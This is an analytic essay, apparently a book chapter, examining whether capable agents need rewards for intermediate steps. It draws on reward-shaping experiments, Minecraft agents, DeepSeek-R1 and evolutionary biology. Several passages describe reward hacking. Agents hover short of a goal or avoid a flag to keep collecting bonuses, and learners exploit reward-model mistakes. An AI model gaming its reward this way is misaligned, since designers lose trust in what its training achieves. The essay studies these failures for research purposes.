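### Experiments with limited agents

#### Too little time to learn

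In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent's main limitation was its short life. It used Q-learning and lived on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate at the next step. The objective was the amount of food eaten in 10,000 steps. In another version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and looked for a good learning rate and amount of exploration for each.

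The best reward function in both versions rewarded eating, but it also gave a hungry agent a higher reward when it had just opened a box. Agents with this reward function ate more over a lifetime than agents with any reward for eating alone. They ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close. In the version with empty boxes, the agents that "played" with the boxes learned the way to them before there was anything to eat. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

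The experiment also included different rewards for the same goal, eating. The simplest gave a positive number for a meal and 0 at all other times, and they did far worse than the best reward overall. The best reward for eating alone gave 0.7 for a meal and −0.005 at all other times. Singh and colleagues explain that this small penalty makes the agent's starting Q-values, which were close to zero, optimistic. By Wiewiora's theorem, with the discount factor of 0.99 used here, subtracting 0.005 from every reward is equivalent to raising all the starting Q-values by 0.5. Some of the differences between reward functions in this experiment therefore come from how optimistic the starting Q-values are. Rewarding box-opening has a further advantage, because the best reward for eating alone, with which it was compared, already makes the starting Q-values optimistic.

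#### Too little foresight

Sorg and colleagues used an even smaller world, a 3-by-3 grid in which walls separate three corridors. The agent is a bird, and a worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The objective is the number of worms eaten. The bird learns a model of where its actions lead and uses it to plan, but only a fixed number of steps ahead. The longest trip to a worm requires looking 8 steps ahead, so a bird that plans fewer steps often can't tell which way to go.

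The researchers tried rewards that combined eating with a bonus for actions the bird hadn't recently taken in the same place. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took that action there, so repeating an action after one step earns nothing and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. They chose the best combination for each planning depth from 0 to 9, then tested each one in 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

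At planning depth 0, the reward made no difference, because a bird that doesn't plan acts at random. At depth 8 or more, rewarding only worms was already optimal. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, because it led the bird to search the corridors systematically when no worm was within its planning range. In some cases, a bird with the bonus did at least as well as one that planned two steps further ahead but was rewarded only for worms.

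The bonus that Sorg and colleagues chose does change the best policy, but this particular limitation doesn't require that. When a planner looks d steps ahead, the potential-based bonuses along its plan add up to

γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀).

The first term estimates the reward that comes after the plan ends, much as a chess program scores the position where it stops searching. If Φ were the true value function, a bird with an accurate learned model could choose correctly by looking one step ahead, and its goal would still be to eat worms. So the experiment shows that a different goal can make up for short foresight, but it doesn't show that a different goal is necessary.

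#### Incomplete senses and faulty models

Singh et al. and Sorg et al. both report an experiment in which the bird can't see the worm until it gets there. The bird can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it assumes that what it currently perceives is all there is to know, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has already checked.

When rewarded only for eating worms, this bird does worse than one that moves at random. After a meal, its model predicts food in the place where it last found some, but the next worm never appears there. The bird gets stuck and eats about 1 worm in a life of 10,000 steps, compared with about 61 for the random bird. With the best reward found, the learning bird eats about 409. That reward gives a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird hasn't done recently. The two papers share this set-up and these weights, so they count as one piece of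 evidence.

In two further experiments, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a model that was wrong about part of its world. The Dark Room has two squares in the middle that the bird can't tell apart. When rewarded only for worms, the bird keeps entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. In the Windy world, a fan blows away from the worm and makes the short route very slow, but the model can't represent that the wind depends on where the worm is. The bird tries to push through the wind when walking around would be quicker.

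The best reward functions in these worlds rewarded eating, gave a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried, and gave a large penalty for being in places where its model kept making errors. The researchers designed the penalty to apply only to systematic errors, not to those caused by chance, such as a failed movement. With this reward, the bird went the long way round. The table gives the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

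| Reward | Hidden worm | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Worms only | 0.009 | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 | 89.5 | 80.6 |
| Reference agent | 115.3 | 90.3 | 82.6 |

In the hidden-worm world, the reference agent keeps track of where the worm could still be. In the other two worlds, the reference agent is the best agent that avoids the squares the model gets wrong.

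The best reward for the Dark Room also worked well in the Windy world, where it led to 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps. The best reward for the Windy world led to 89.6 in the Dark Room. A version with rounded weights did nearly as well as the best reward in each world. So the gain didn't depend on tuning the reward to one world, although Sorg and colleagues call this result small and preliminary.

These rewards have little in common with those that helped the bird find hidden worms. Wanting variety helps a bird that forgets where it has looked, while disliking being wrong helps a bird with a faulty model. A curiosity bonus for surprises would have drawn the second bird towards the squares it needed to avoid. So what Taylor calls an especially intelligent goal may help only agents with a particular limitation, and could hold back others.

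#### Coarse estimates

In their last experiment, Sorg and colleagues used a standard textbook problem, the acrobot. It is a swinging arm with two links and a motor only at the joint between them, and the task is to raise its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The agent used Q-learning, but its estimates lumped similar positions together. The researchers varied how finely it distinguished positions and measured the total time it took to complete 50 attempts.

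Rewarding the height of the tip shortened this time at every resolution except the coarsest. The best reward they found was about h − 0.1 per step, where the height h runs from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. The designer could often gain more by changing the reward than by making the estimates finer.

An agent could exploit this reward by keeping the tip just below the line. It would earn about 0.4 at every step indefinitely, whereas crossing the line would stop the rewards. The Q-learner evidently didn't discover this in 50 attempts. A more capable agent might, and would then do worse by the designer's objective than an agent given a plain penalty for each step. So a reward that compensates for an agent's limitation can lead to worse results once the agent no longer has that limitation.

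#### How far the experiments support Taylor

Most of these agents are planners, so we can treat the reward function as their goal. In the hidden-worm world, a bird that wants variety as well as worms gets far more worms than a bird with the same machinery that wants only worms. Taylor's first step needs a case like this, because no change in starting expectations explains the result.

But the researchers measured success by the designer's objective. Food is a plausible convergent means, but nobody checked whether the birds also became better at getting other useful things. The improvements also came from searches in which the researchers simulated the agent's life under many rewards, so the designer supplied some of the knowledge that the agent lacked. And in the hidden-worm world, a better memory helped more than a better goal, since the reference agent ate 115 worms per 1,000 steps without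 being rewarded for variety.

Sorg and colleagues also couldn't find the best settings for each agent, so they compared conventional agents with otherwise identical agents that had better rewards. In the acrobot experiment, for example, a different learning rate might have narrowed the gap. This problem matters less in the box experiment, where the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each reward.

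### Rewarding what the agent learns

Lidayan and colleagues offer a more recent theory of why such bonuses help and when they do harm. They treat learning as a decision problem in which the agent's situation includes both where it is and everything it has observed. Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed it can eat. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush is a better source of food, but going there takes energy. A caterpillar that takes its future learning into account when it plans will consider that, if the bush is empty, it can return to the weed and stay there.

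The value of such a situation is the return that an ideal learner could expect from it. Lidayan and colleagues split this into two parts:

value = value of opportunity + value of information.

The value of opportunity is what the learner could expect from its physical position if it knew only what it knew at the start. The value of information is how much its observations since then improve that expectation. Exploring an empty part of a maze has positive value of information because it leaves less area to search, but watching random television channels has none, however surprising they are.

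On this account, a bonus helps when it signals a value that the agent would otherwise underestimate. Most curiosity bonuses signal the value of information, which common learning algorithms don't take into account by themselves. A bonus for being near the goal signals opportunity. A bonus does harm when it is a poor guide to both information and opportunity, as with the television, which keeps surprising the agent without giving it useful information.

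The designer can also apply the idea of a potential to knowledge by choosing a potential φ(h), where h is the agent's history so far, and adding a bonus of γφ(new history) − φ(old history) at each step. The bonuses cancel as they did in the 1999 theorem. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the learning algorithm that is best with these bonuses is also best without them, and that only bonuses of this form can guarantee this in every such problem.

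The researchers tested the result on a system that trains other learners. Each learner had ten pulls on two slot machines, one of which paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%. Without a bonus, the training system slowly learned to produce learners that didn't use too many pulls trying both machines. When the researchers gave it a bonus for each pull of whichever machine paid out first, it produced learners that stuck with that machine even if it was the bad one. When they instead used the number of those pulls as a potential, the system improved faster than it did without a bonus and still reached the optimal strategy.

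A single learner in a single environment needs a stronger condition, because the policy it ends up with is what matters. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the bonus is safe in the long run if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. As training continues, the amount such a potential can still rise becomes arbitrarily small, so the bonus eventually can't make a noticeably worse policy look better than the best one.

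One of their illustrations resembles the combination lock, with 100 levers in place of 20 steps. Only one lever gives a reward, and the potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. A version of Q-learning with a neural network tried more levers with this bonus than without it, and still ended up pulling the correct lever every time. A bonus for variety in the agent's last ten pulls had a worse effect, because the agent kept switching between the correct lever and others that made its behaviour more varied.

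Their larger experiment uses Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to build up momentum by first driving up the opposite slope. It loses a point at every step until it reaches the flag. The researchers compared three ways of rewarding distance from the bottom of the valley:

- **A bonus for the current distance** made the car climb higher early in training, but it later learned to avoid the flag so that it could go on collecting the bonus.
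- **The current distance as a potential** kept the best policy the same but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car had to pay back the bonus whenever it rolled down to gather speed.
- **The greatest distance so far as a potential**, smoothed to reduce the effect of lucky runs, helped the car reach the flag sooner and gave it no reason to avoid it.

The greatest distance so far can be a potential over histories but not over physical states, because it depends on the past. It meets both conditions because it never falls and the valley's width limits it. Lidayan and colleagues suggest treating curiosity similarly. The designer could reward the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Random channels can't raise this accuracy indefinitely, so the agent would have no reason to keep watching them.

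Forbes and co-authors (2024) protect the optimum in a different way, by adjusting the potential at the end of each episode so that all the earlier bonuses cancel out. Lidayan and colleagues object that this doesn't suit bonuses for information, since what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

If a designer can reward exploration and knowledge without changing the agent's final policy, many apparent examples of a more intelligent goal are better described as temporary help with learning. The bird that can't see its worms is harder to describe this way. Singh and colleagues argue that ordinary shaping can't help it, because the best policy for eating worms under its model gets stuck, and shaping is designed to preserve that policy. A bonus that fades as the bird gains knowledge would have a similar problem. Once the bonus had faded, the bird would again wait where it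 last found food, because its memory would be no better than before.

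## Whether stronger learners still need rewards for intermediate steps

One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a paperclip maximizer would be held back by its lack of curiosity. It would study only paperclips, while an agent that enjoyed science would learn about electromagnetism and overtake it. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who says this is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does. If electromagnetism is useful for making paperclips, an agent that predicts consequences at least as well as we do will realise this and study it for that reason, without needing to enjoy science.

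This answer assumes that the agent is already good at predicting consequences. Someone who has never heard of Minecraft can't see that digging stone leads to iron, and neither can a learner that starts from random settings. Taylor's example concerns learners that start this way, so she and Yudkowsky could both be right. In that case, rewards for intermediate steps should matter less as learners improve, and a strong enough learner should need only a reward for the end itself, or even just an instruction to pursue it.

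### Milestones and human examples in Minecraft

Minecraft players start with nothing in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, they must collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron, and make an iron pickaxe. Killing the Ender Dragon, which counts as finishing the game, takes many more steps, but for years researchers used getting a diamond as their test because that was hard enough.

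The MineRL contests, which began in 2019, gave entrants recordings of expert human play and limited how much practice their agents could have. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) says that rewards were so sparse that entrants would need efficient exploration, human examples or reward shaping. Agents still earned a reward the first time they obtained each item on the way to the diamond, according to *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an agent built for the contest. Even with these milestone rewards and the recordings, no team got a diamond in 2019. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the best team reached the last item before it.

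#### The same rewards with different starting points

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI used much more human play in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). They hired people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to guess which keys a player was pressing in a video. They then used that network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained another network on the labeled video to imitate the players.

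Their agents used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, so they were very unlikely to make early progress by chance. An agent already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row to get one log. If it pressed or released the button at random at each step, it would succeed less than once in 10^18 attempts.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes. They rewarded every item in the sequence, with higher rewards for later items. All the agents had the same reward function but began with different habits.

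| What the agent had learned beforehand | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Some sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| To imitate online videos | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| To imitate online videos, then videos of the early game in particular | Diamonds in almost 20% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Human players with the same goal and time limit found diamonds in 15% of games and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

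These results weaken Taylor's example in one respect, because rewarding the means was almost useless to an agent without suitable habits. A reward for smelting iron can't teach anything to an agent that never smelts any. Milestones divide a long search into shorter ones, but the agent must still be able to reach each one from the last by something like luck.

The agents could also lose useful skills before they could use them. When Baker and colleagues removed a penalty that kept the agent's behaviour close to what it had learned from videos, the agent got no further than making crafting tables. The researchers think that while it was learning to chop wood, it forgot how to do the later steps, which had not yet brought it any reward.

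#### Agents that learn a model of the game

DreamerV3, an agent from Google DeepMind, got diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and *Nature* published the work in 2025. The agent learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on imagined sequences of 16 steps. A separate network estimates the rewards that would follow each sequence. Other algorithms the researchers tested reached the iron pickaxe, but only DreamerV3 found diamonds, and it did so reliably.

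A learned model helps with the problem illustrated earlier by the combination lock, where information about a reward spreads back only one step at a time. *World Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that model-free methods struggle to carry sparse signals back over long periods. But ZME Science's *Google's AI Mastered Minecraft Without Being Taught* reports that DreamerV3 received small rewards as it made progress, rather than a single reward at the end. Its success therefore shows that a better learner can manage without human examples, but doesn't show whether it still needs rewards for intermediate steps.

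Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a furnace, each with its own reward. When the agent played, it received the tasks as prompts in a fixed order. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%. People supplied the plan as well as the examples, so the agent never had to work out that iron was useful for getting diamonds.

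Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 shows why a reward for the diamond alone would have been a poor guide. At 20 actions per second, a reward loses half its value for every 12 seconds or so that the agent has to wait for it. Getting a diamond takes over 20,000 actions. From the start of the game, the value of a reward that far away is

0.997^20,000 ≈ 8 × 10^−27

of its full value. Even a perfect planner with this discount factor would have almost no reason to prefer a path to the diamond over some tiny, immediate reward. The designers could raise the discount factor, but learning the value of distant rewards then becomes harder. So part of what looks like a need for milestones comes from how impatient the designers make the agent.

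#### A team that finishes the game

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes how four copies of an agent based on a language model played together in a random world and killed the Ender Dragon. The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game, which gave killing the dragon as the only criterion of success. The researchers provided no list of milestones and report no training on Minecraft rewards. The agents wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters, died 605 times, and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

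Their fight with the dragon is a good example of what Yudkowsky describes. For nearly eight hours after opening the portal to its lair, the team attacked the dragon, but it kept regaining its health. Then one agent pointed out that ten crystals on top of tall pillars were healing it, and worked out that the team could reach them by stacking dirt. The team spent 4 hours and 40 minutes destroying all ten, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. Nobody had offered the agents a reward for destroying crystals, but they did it because they understood that it would help them kill the dragon.

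The team had considerable help, however. The programming library it used, Mineflayer, reported the positions of nearby blocks, including those hidden behind rock, and planned walking routes. The game was on Easy difficulty. The model already knew a great deal about Minecraft from training, and Faldor and colleagues say that the run doesn't show whether it could play a game it had never seen. They report only one run, so we can't tell how often the team would succeed. They also mention two earlier dragon kills by hobby projects, one by a single Claude Opus 5 agent using 37 ready-made tools and the other by a system playing a fixed world in Peaceful mode.

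Other agents that control the game through programs still fail for reasons unrelated to their goals. *EviCraft* (2026) found that agents completed few tasks even when they reached their targets sooner, because it was hard to fight by calling one program at a time. More rewards for finding targets wouldn't necessarily solve this.

| System | Human examples | What earned a reward | Furthest result |
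|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL entries, 2019 | Recordings of expert play | The first of each item | The last item before a diamond |
| VPT, 2022 | About 70,000 hours of video, plus labelled play | Each item in the sequence | Diamond pickaxe |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | None | Progress towards a diamond | Diamond |
| Dreamer 4, 2025 | 2,541 hours of play | 20 separate tasks | Diamond |
| Gemini 4 Argon team, 2026 | General training data that covered Minecraft | No game rewards reported | Ender Dragon |

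Taylor's claim that rewarding victory alone fails in practice is therefore still plausible for a learner that starts from nothing, because it would almost never win by chance. One of OpenAI's agents made little progress even with rewards for milestones. But none of these experiments compared otherwise identical agents with and without milestone rewards, so they don't test her claim directly. If she means that agents must be rewarded for intermediate steps to win Minecraft, her claim is no longer true.

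A learner's failure isn't always due to its reward, because what it perceives can matter as much. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with a conventional reinforcement learner on simpler games. On DoorKey, a small grid puzzle in which the agent needs a key to get through a door, the conventional learner scored 0 out of 100, while the paper's method scored 100, in some cases after one revision of its policy. But in another grid game, where the agent has to avoid moving obstacles, the conventional learner scored about 5 when it could see the whole grid and 91 when it could see only a 7-by-7 area.

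### Language models rewarded for the final answer

Mathematics problems allow a similar test with language models, because a program can check the final answer without judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek ran such a test on a large scale. It took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it with reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples of long reasoning. The model, called R1-Zero, earned reward for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, but not for getting individual steps right.

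During training, the model's first-attempt success rate on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. These behaviors help solve almost any hard problem, and they appeared even though they weren't directly rewarded.

DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, using a model trained to judge them, and gave three reasons for abandoning this. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a given step is correct. Third, using a model to judge steps encourages reward hacking, in which the learner raises its scores without reasoning better, and retraining the judging model takes extra computation. The researchers still found such models useful for choosing among several finished answers.

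The result depended on how capable the model was beforehand. A smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 47% of the competition problems after DeepSeek trained it with a similar method. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model to imitate R1's solutions, including the intermediate steps, it solved about 73%. Training for R1 itself, the version DeepSeek released for general use, also began with some worked examples, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

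#### Whether step-by-step feedback contains more information

Feedback on every step seems to give a learner much more information than a single score at the end. If a solution with 20 steps fails, the final score doesn't show which step was wrong. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie studied how much this matters when a learner must find a good policy from a fixed collection of recorded attempts. They compared learning from a reward for each step with learning from only the total reward for each attempt.

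They proved that learning from totals may take more attempts than learning from a reward at each step, but only by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps (like the square or the cube, for example), not exponentially. The method is to look for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals. Many such rules might fit a single attempt, but a rule that fits a large and varied collection of attempts will also predict the totals of other policies reasonably well. They conclude that if step-by-step feedback works better in practice, the likely cause is the learning algorithm, not a lack of information in the totals.

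The proof assumes that the reward rules the learner chooses from include the true one, and that the recorded attempts cover the situations a good policy would reach and the actions it would take there. We can measure coverage by how much more often a good policy takes an action in some situation than the recorded attempts do. In the combination lock with 20 steps, a perfect policy always takes the correct last action, while a random learner gets that far and takes it once in 2^20 attempts on average. The ratio is about a million, and it doubles with every added step. So the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a random learner's attempts at the lock, which is the kind of case Taylor has in mind. Attempts by a model that already solves some problems provide much better coverage.

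Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also showed how to turn a final score into rewards for individual steps without changing which policy is best. If a model can complete the same partial solution many times and a program checks the answers, the reward for a step can be how much that step changes the model's chance of success.

| Point in the solution | Chance of finishing correctly | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
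| Before the first step | 0.2 | |
| After step 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After step 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| After step 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| After the final, correct answer | 1 | 0.1 |

The rewards add up to 0.8, the final score of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.2. The intermediate chances cancel, as potentials did in the shaping theorem. These rewards show that step 2 was a mistake and step 3 was the important one, without giving the learner a new goal. The disadvantage is the extra computation needed to finish each partial solution many times.

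### Why an accurate reward can be a poor teacher

A learner can improve very slowly even when its reward expresses the designer's objective perfectly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Noam Razin and colleagues studied language models that learn from a reward model, a network that scores their answers. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it correctly identifies the better of two answers. Razin and colleagues proved that even with a perfectly accurate reward model, a language model improves very slowly if the answers it tends to produce all get nearly the same score, because such small differences give it little guidance.

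The lock is an extreme case. A reward for opening it is perfectly accurate from the designer's point of view, but nearly all of a random learner's attempts score 0. To see how much this slows learning, suppose a learner succeeds with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of its reward, which measures how much the reward varies between attempts, is

p × (1 − p).

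In a simple policy-gradient method that treats each attempt as a single choice between success and failure, the size of the average update towards success is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. For the random learner, this is about one in a million. For a model that succeeds 16% of the time, as DeepSeek's did before reinforcement learning, it is about 0.13, more than 100,000 times larger.

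DeepSeek's training method compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none is above average and the learner gets no guidance. With 16 answers per question and a 16% chance of success on each, about 94% of groups contain at least one correct answer. For the random learner in the lock, only about 1 group in 65,000 would contain a success. (Real competition problems vary in difficulty, so a model with the same average would still get no guidance on the hardest ones.)

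Razin and colleagues tested their theory on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model in place of the true objective. They trained several other reward models to approximate it, varying the proportion of training answers that came from the language model they were going to train. They also made a reward model that ranked all answers correctly but gave them very similar scores. The language model improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward model than with some of the less accurate ones. In further experiments, the reward model that worked best for one language model wasn't always the best for another.

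This supports the reward-function version of Taylor's first step, even for modern language models, since how well a reward works depends on what the learner can already do. It doesn't support the learned-goal version. The slow reward model and the true objective rank all answers in the same order, so the comparison is again between two ways of writing down much the same goal. A less accurate reward model may also lose its advantage in longer training, once the learner starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

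### More general learners or borrowed habits

These results could mean that stronger learners are closer to being orthogonal. If an agent understands how the world works, it can be given almost any goal and will find the means itself, as Yudkowsky expects. But pretraining might instead have replaced milestone rewards. People have already discovered that iron is useful and that calculations are worth checking, and a model trained on their videos and writing starts with those discoveries.

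OpenAI's Minecraft experiment is the clearest evidence for the role of pretraining. Among agents with the same rewards, those with more relevant human examples got much further. DeepSeek's smaller model also gained more from imitating good solutions than from rewards for correct answers. Even the Gemini team told its agents to adopt some useful habits, such as building reusable tools, checking the results of their actions, and writing down lessons for each other. Faldor and colleagues let the agents decide which tools to build and which lessons to record, but a designer had already told them that both were worth having.

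DreamerV3 is the best evidence that human examples don't explain every success, because it succeeded without any, but it was rewarded for progress. The Gemini team had human knowledge but, as far as we know, no rewards for progress. Every successful Minecraft agent described here had human knowledge, rewards for progress, or both. Testing a strong learner with neither would show whether it can find useful means entirely by itself.

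*Orthogonality is expensive* offers a way to combine the two explanations. It argues that complete generality requires too much computation, so real architectures fall somewhere between a specialist and a fully general planner. Storing solutions to common problems takes less computation than working them out again each time. On this view, a pretrained model has a large store of solutions to problems that people have faced. It can pursue many goals well because many of them require the same means, but it should do worse with goals whose means are unfamiliar.

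Researchers could test this with a version of Minecraft in which the recipes have been shuffled, so that pickaxes might require wool and portals might require bread. They would try several final goals, rewarding some agents only for reaching the goal and others for milestones as well. If milestone rewards made little difference even in the shuffled game, that would suggest that the agents could find the means to unfamiliar ends without help. If those rewards became important again, human knowledge had probably substituted for them in the ordinary game.

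It also matters whether the borrowed habits are beliefs or something closer to final goals. Yudkowsky's argument requires only a belief, such as that iron is useful for killing dragons. Learning to collect iron whatever the goal is would be closer to having a final goal, like the agent that collected more keys than it could use. The Gemini run is weak evidence that its agents didn't value resources for their own sake. The session continued for about a day after the dragon died, but the players ran only 56 more programs, down from about 100 per hour. Agents that valued resources in themselves would probably have kept mining. However, these agents may have slowed down only because their instructions treated the dragon's death as the end of the task.

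## Inclusive fitness and the motives evolution produced

In every Minecraft experiment, people chose the rewards or instructions. Animals have no designer, so they are a separate test of Taylor's claim that the best way to serve an end may be to want something else. If evolution had produced animals that simply wanted to spread their genes, her argument would lose one of its two cases.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

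The biologist W. D. Hamilton developed the idea of inclusive fitness to explain why animals sometimes help others even when doing so reduces their own chances of surviving or reproducing. Earlier mathematical models of natural selection could account for almost none of this behaviour except parental care. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, pointed out that an animal's full siblings are as likely as its offspring to carry a copy of a given one of its genes, with a chance of one half in each case. A gene that makes its carrier help siblings can therefore spread for the same reason as a gene that makes its carrier feed its young.

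An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of adult offspring it would produce without help or harm from others, plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each multiplied by their relatedness, r. For full siblings r is 1/2, for half-siblings 1/4, for cousins 1/8, and for strangers effectively 0. Leaving out the effects of others prevents double counting, because the same act of help would otherwise raise the fitness of both the helper and the receiver.

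Hamilton's rule follows from this. Selection favours helping a relative when

r × B > C,

where B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and C is the number the helper loses. Suppose a bird gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more. The effect on its inclusive fitness is 1/2 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, so a gene for this behaviour tends to spread. If the bird did the same for a cousin, the effect would be 1/8 × 3 − 1 = −0.625, and the gene would tend to disappear. The bird doesn't have to do this sum. If nest-mates are usually siblings, a tendency to help whoever grew up in the same nest will have much the same effect.

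Hamilton concluded that organisms should behave so that each one "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". He proved only that, in a model where organisms mate at random and reproduce only once, average inclusive fitness always rises if individuals only help their neighbours. If they can also harm them, selection may overshoot the peak and lower the average. Biologists still dispute how generally selection maximizes inclusive fitness. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) repeats a textbook example in which selection lowers the average number of offspring. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and outcompetes them. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit.

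Taylor's argument doesn't depend on this dispute. She needs only the weaker claim that some motives lead to higher inclusive fitness than others and so tend to become more common.

### What animals want instead

Animals have hunger, pain, lust and attachment to their young, and none of these motives refers to genes. Each responds to something the animal can sense, such as an empty stomach or the cry of an infant. Acting on these motives usually raised fitness in the conditions where they evolved.

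Research on animal behaviour shows how loose this connection can be. In the 1930s, Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen studied how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of the nest. The goose stretches out its neck, hooks its bill over the egg and draws it back. If someone removes the egg after the movement has started, the goose often keeps drawing its bill towards the nest. This fixed action pattern is hard to explain as a plan for getting goslings, because continuing would serve no purpose once the egg was gone.

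Tinbergen also studied supernormal stimuli, which are exaggerated imitations that provoke a stronger response than the real thing. Oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than one of their own. Herring gull chicks, which peck at a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Size and contrast were good guides to eggs and bills before people made imitations. An oystercatcher that wanted descendants and understood how they are produced would have ignored an egg too large for any oystercatcher to lay.

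The simpler description of the oystercatcher is that its motive responds to large, egg-shaped objects. Since different beliefs and goals can lead to the same behaviour, the bird's behaviour also fits a desire for descendants combined with a false belief that the giant egg will produce them. But that description adds a concept to the bird's mind without explaining any more of what it does.

Around 1990, the anthropologists Donald Symons and John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that people, like other organisms, execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. Selection leaves behind mechanisms that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce, and these keep operating whether or not they still help. People have a taste for sugar because sweetness once meant ripe fruit, and the same taste now leads them to buy sweets.

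Human behavioural ecology, a rival tradition, treats people as if they maximized fitness and tests the predictions that follow. Mace writes in *When not to have another baby* that researchers can in theory calculate the timing of births that maximizes fitness for any given environment and its constraints. The best number of births is below the maximum possible, because parents have to weigh the number of children against how well each one does.

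The two traditions can agree about what animals want. A behavioural ecologist can predict the spacing of births without claiming that parents think about genes. The traditions disagree about what happens when conditions change. A creature that adjusts its behaviour to maximize fitness should find the new best family size, while one that executes old adaptations may keep following cues that no longer work. Taylor's argument requires only that organisms lack a direct desire for fitness, which both sides can accept.

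### Why no animal seems to want fitness

Taylor argues that an animal that pursued fitness skilfully should have left more descendants than its rivals, so the absence of a desire for inclusive fitness suggests that the space of designs evolution searches is probably not orthogonal.

The inference is sound only if selection would have produced such an animal had the design worked well. At least four explanations could account for the absence, and they affect her argument differently.

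| Explanation | Consequence for Taylor's inference | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The desire would guide a limited animal badly | Supports it | Simulated animals that do worse when fitness is all they want, with the same machinery |
| Genes cannot specify so abstract a concept | Supports a weaker conclusion, that some goals are unavailable | No known way for genes to attach a motive to a concept that an animal has to learn |
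| Mutation never produced it | Does not support it | An artificial animal with this desire that outcompetes natural ones |
| Humans have had the concept for too short a time | Counts against it in the human case | A desire for descendants that spreads over many generations |

#### A poor guide for a limited animal

An animal that wanted only fitness would have to work out everything else for itself, including that it should eat, that some berries are poisonous and that cliffs are dangerous. It could learn little from experience, because the result it cared about would arrive mostly after its death. Its problem would be worse than the combination lock described earlier, where the learner could try again after failing. Hunger and pain, by contrast, give an animal feedback within minutes or seconds.

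The closest experimental parallel comes from Singh and colleagues, whose simulated animals ate more when they were also rewarded for opening boxes. Natural selection can search for such rewards over many generations, much as the researchers did. Economists have modelled when selection would favour such substitutes for fitness. Jacob Cannell (2023) puts the same explanation more strongly in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, writing that a mind built only to pursue fitness would probably have been "a stupid failure of a design".

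This explanation supports Taylor's argument because it attributes the difference to the goal, while the brain stays the same. A defender of the strong form can reply that the animal's only problem is working out how to achieve fitness, which is the one difficulty the strong form allows. But that reply doesn't defend the real-world form, since actual nervous systems would still do better with some goals than with others.

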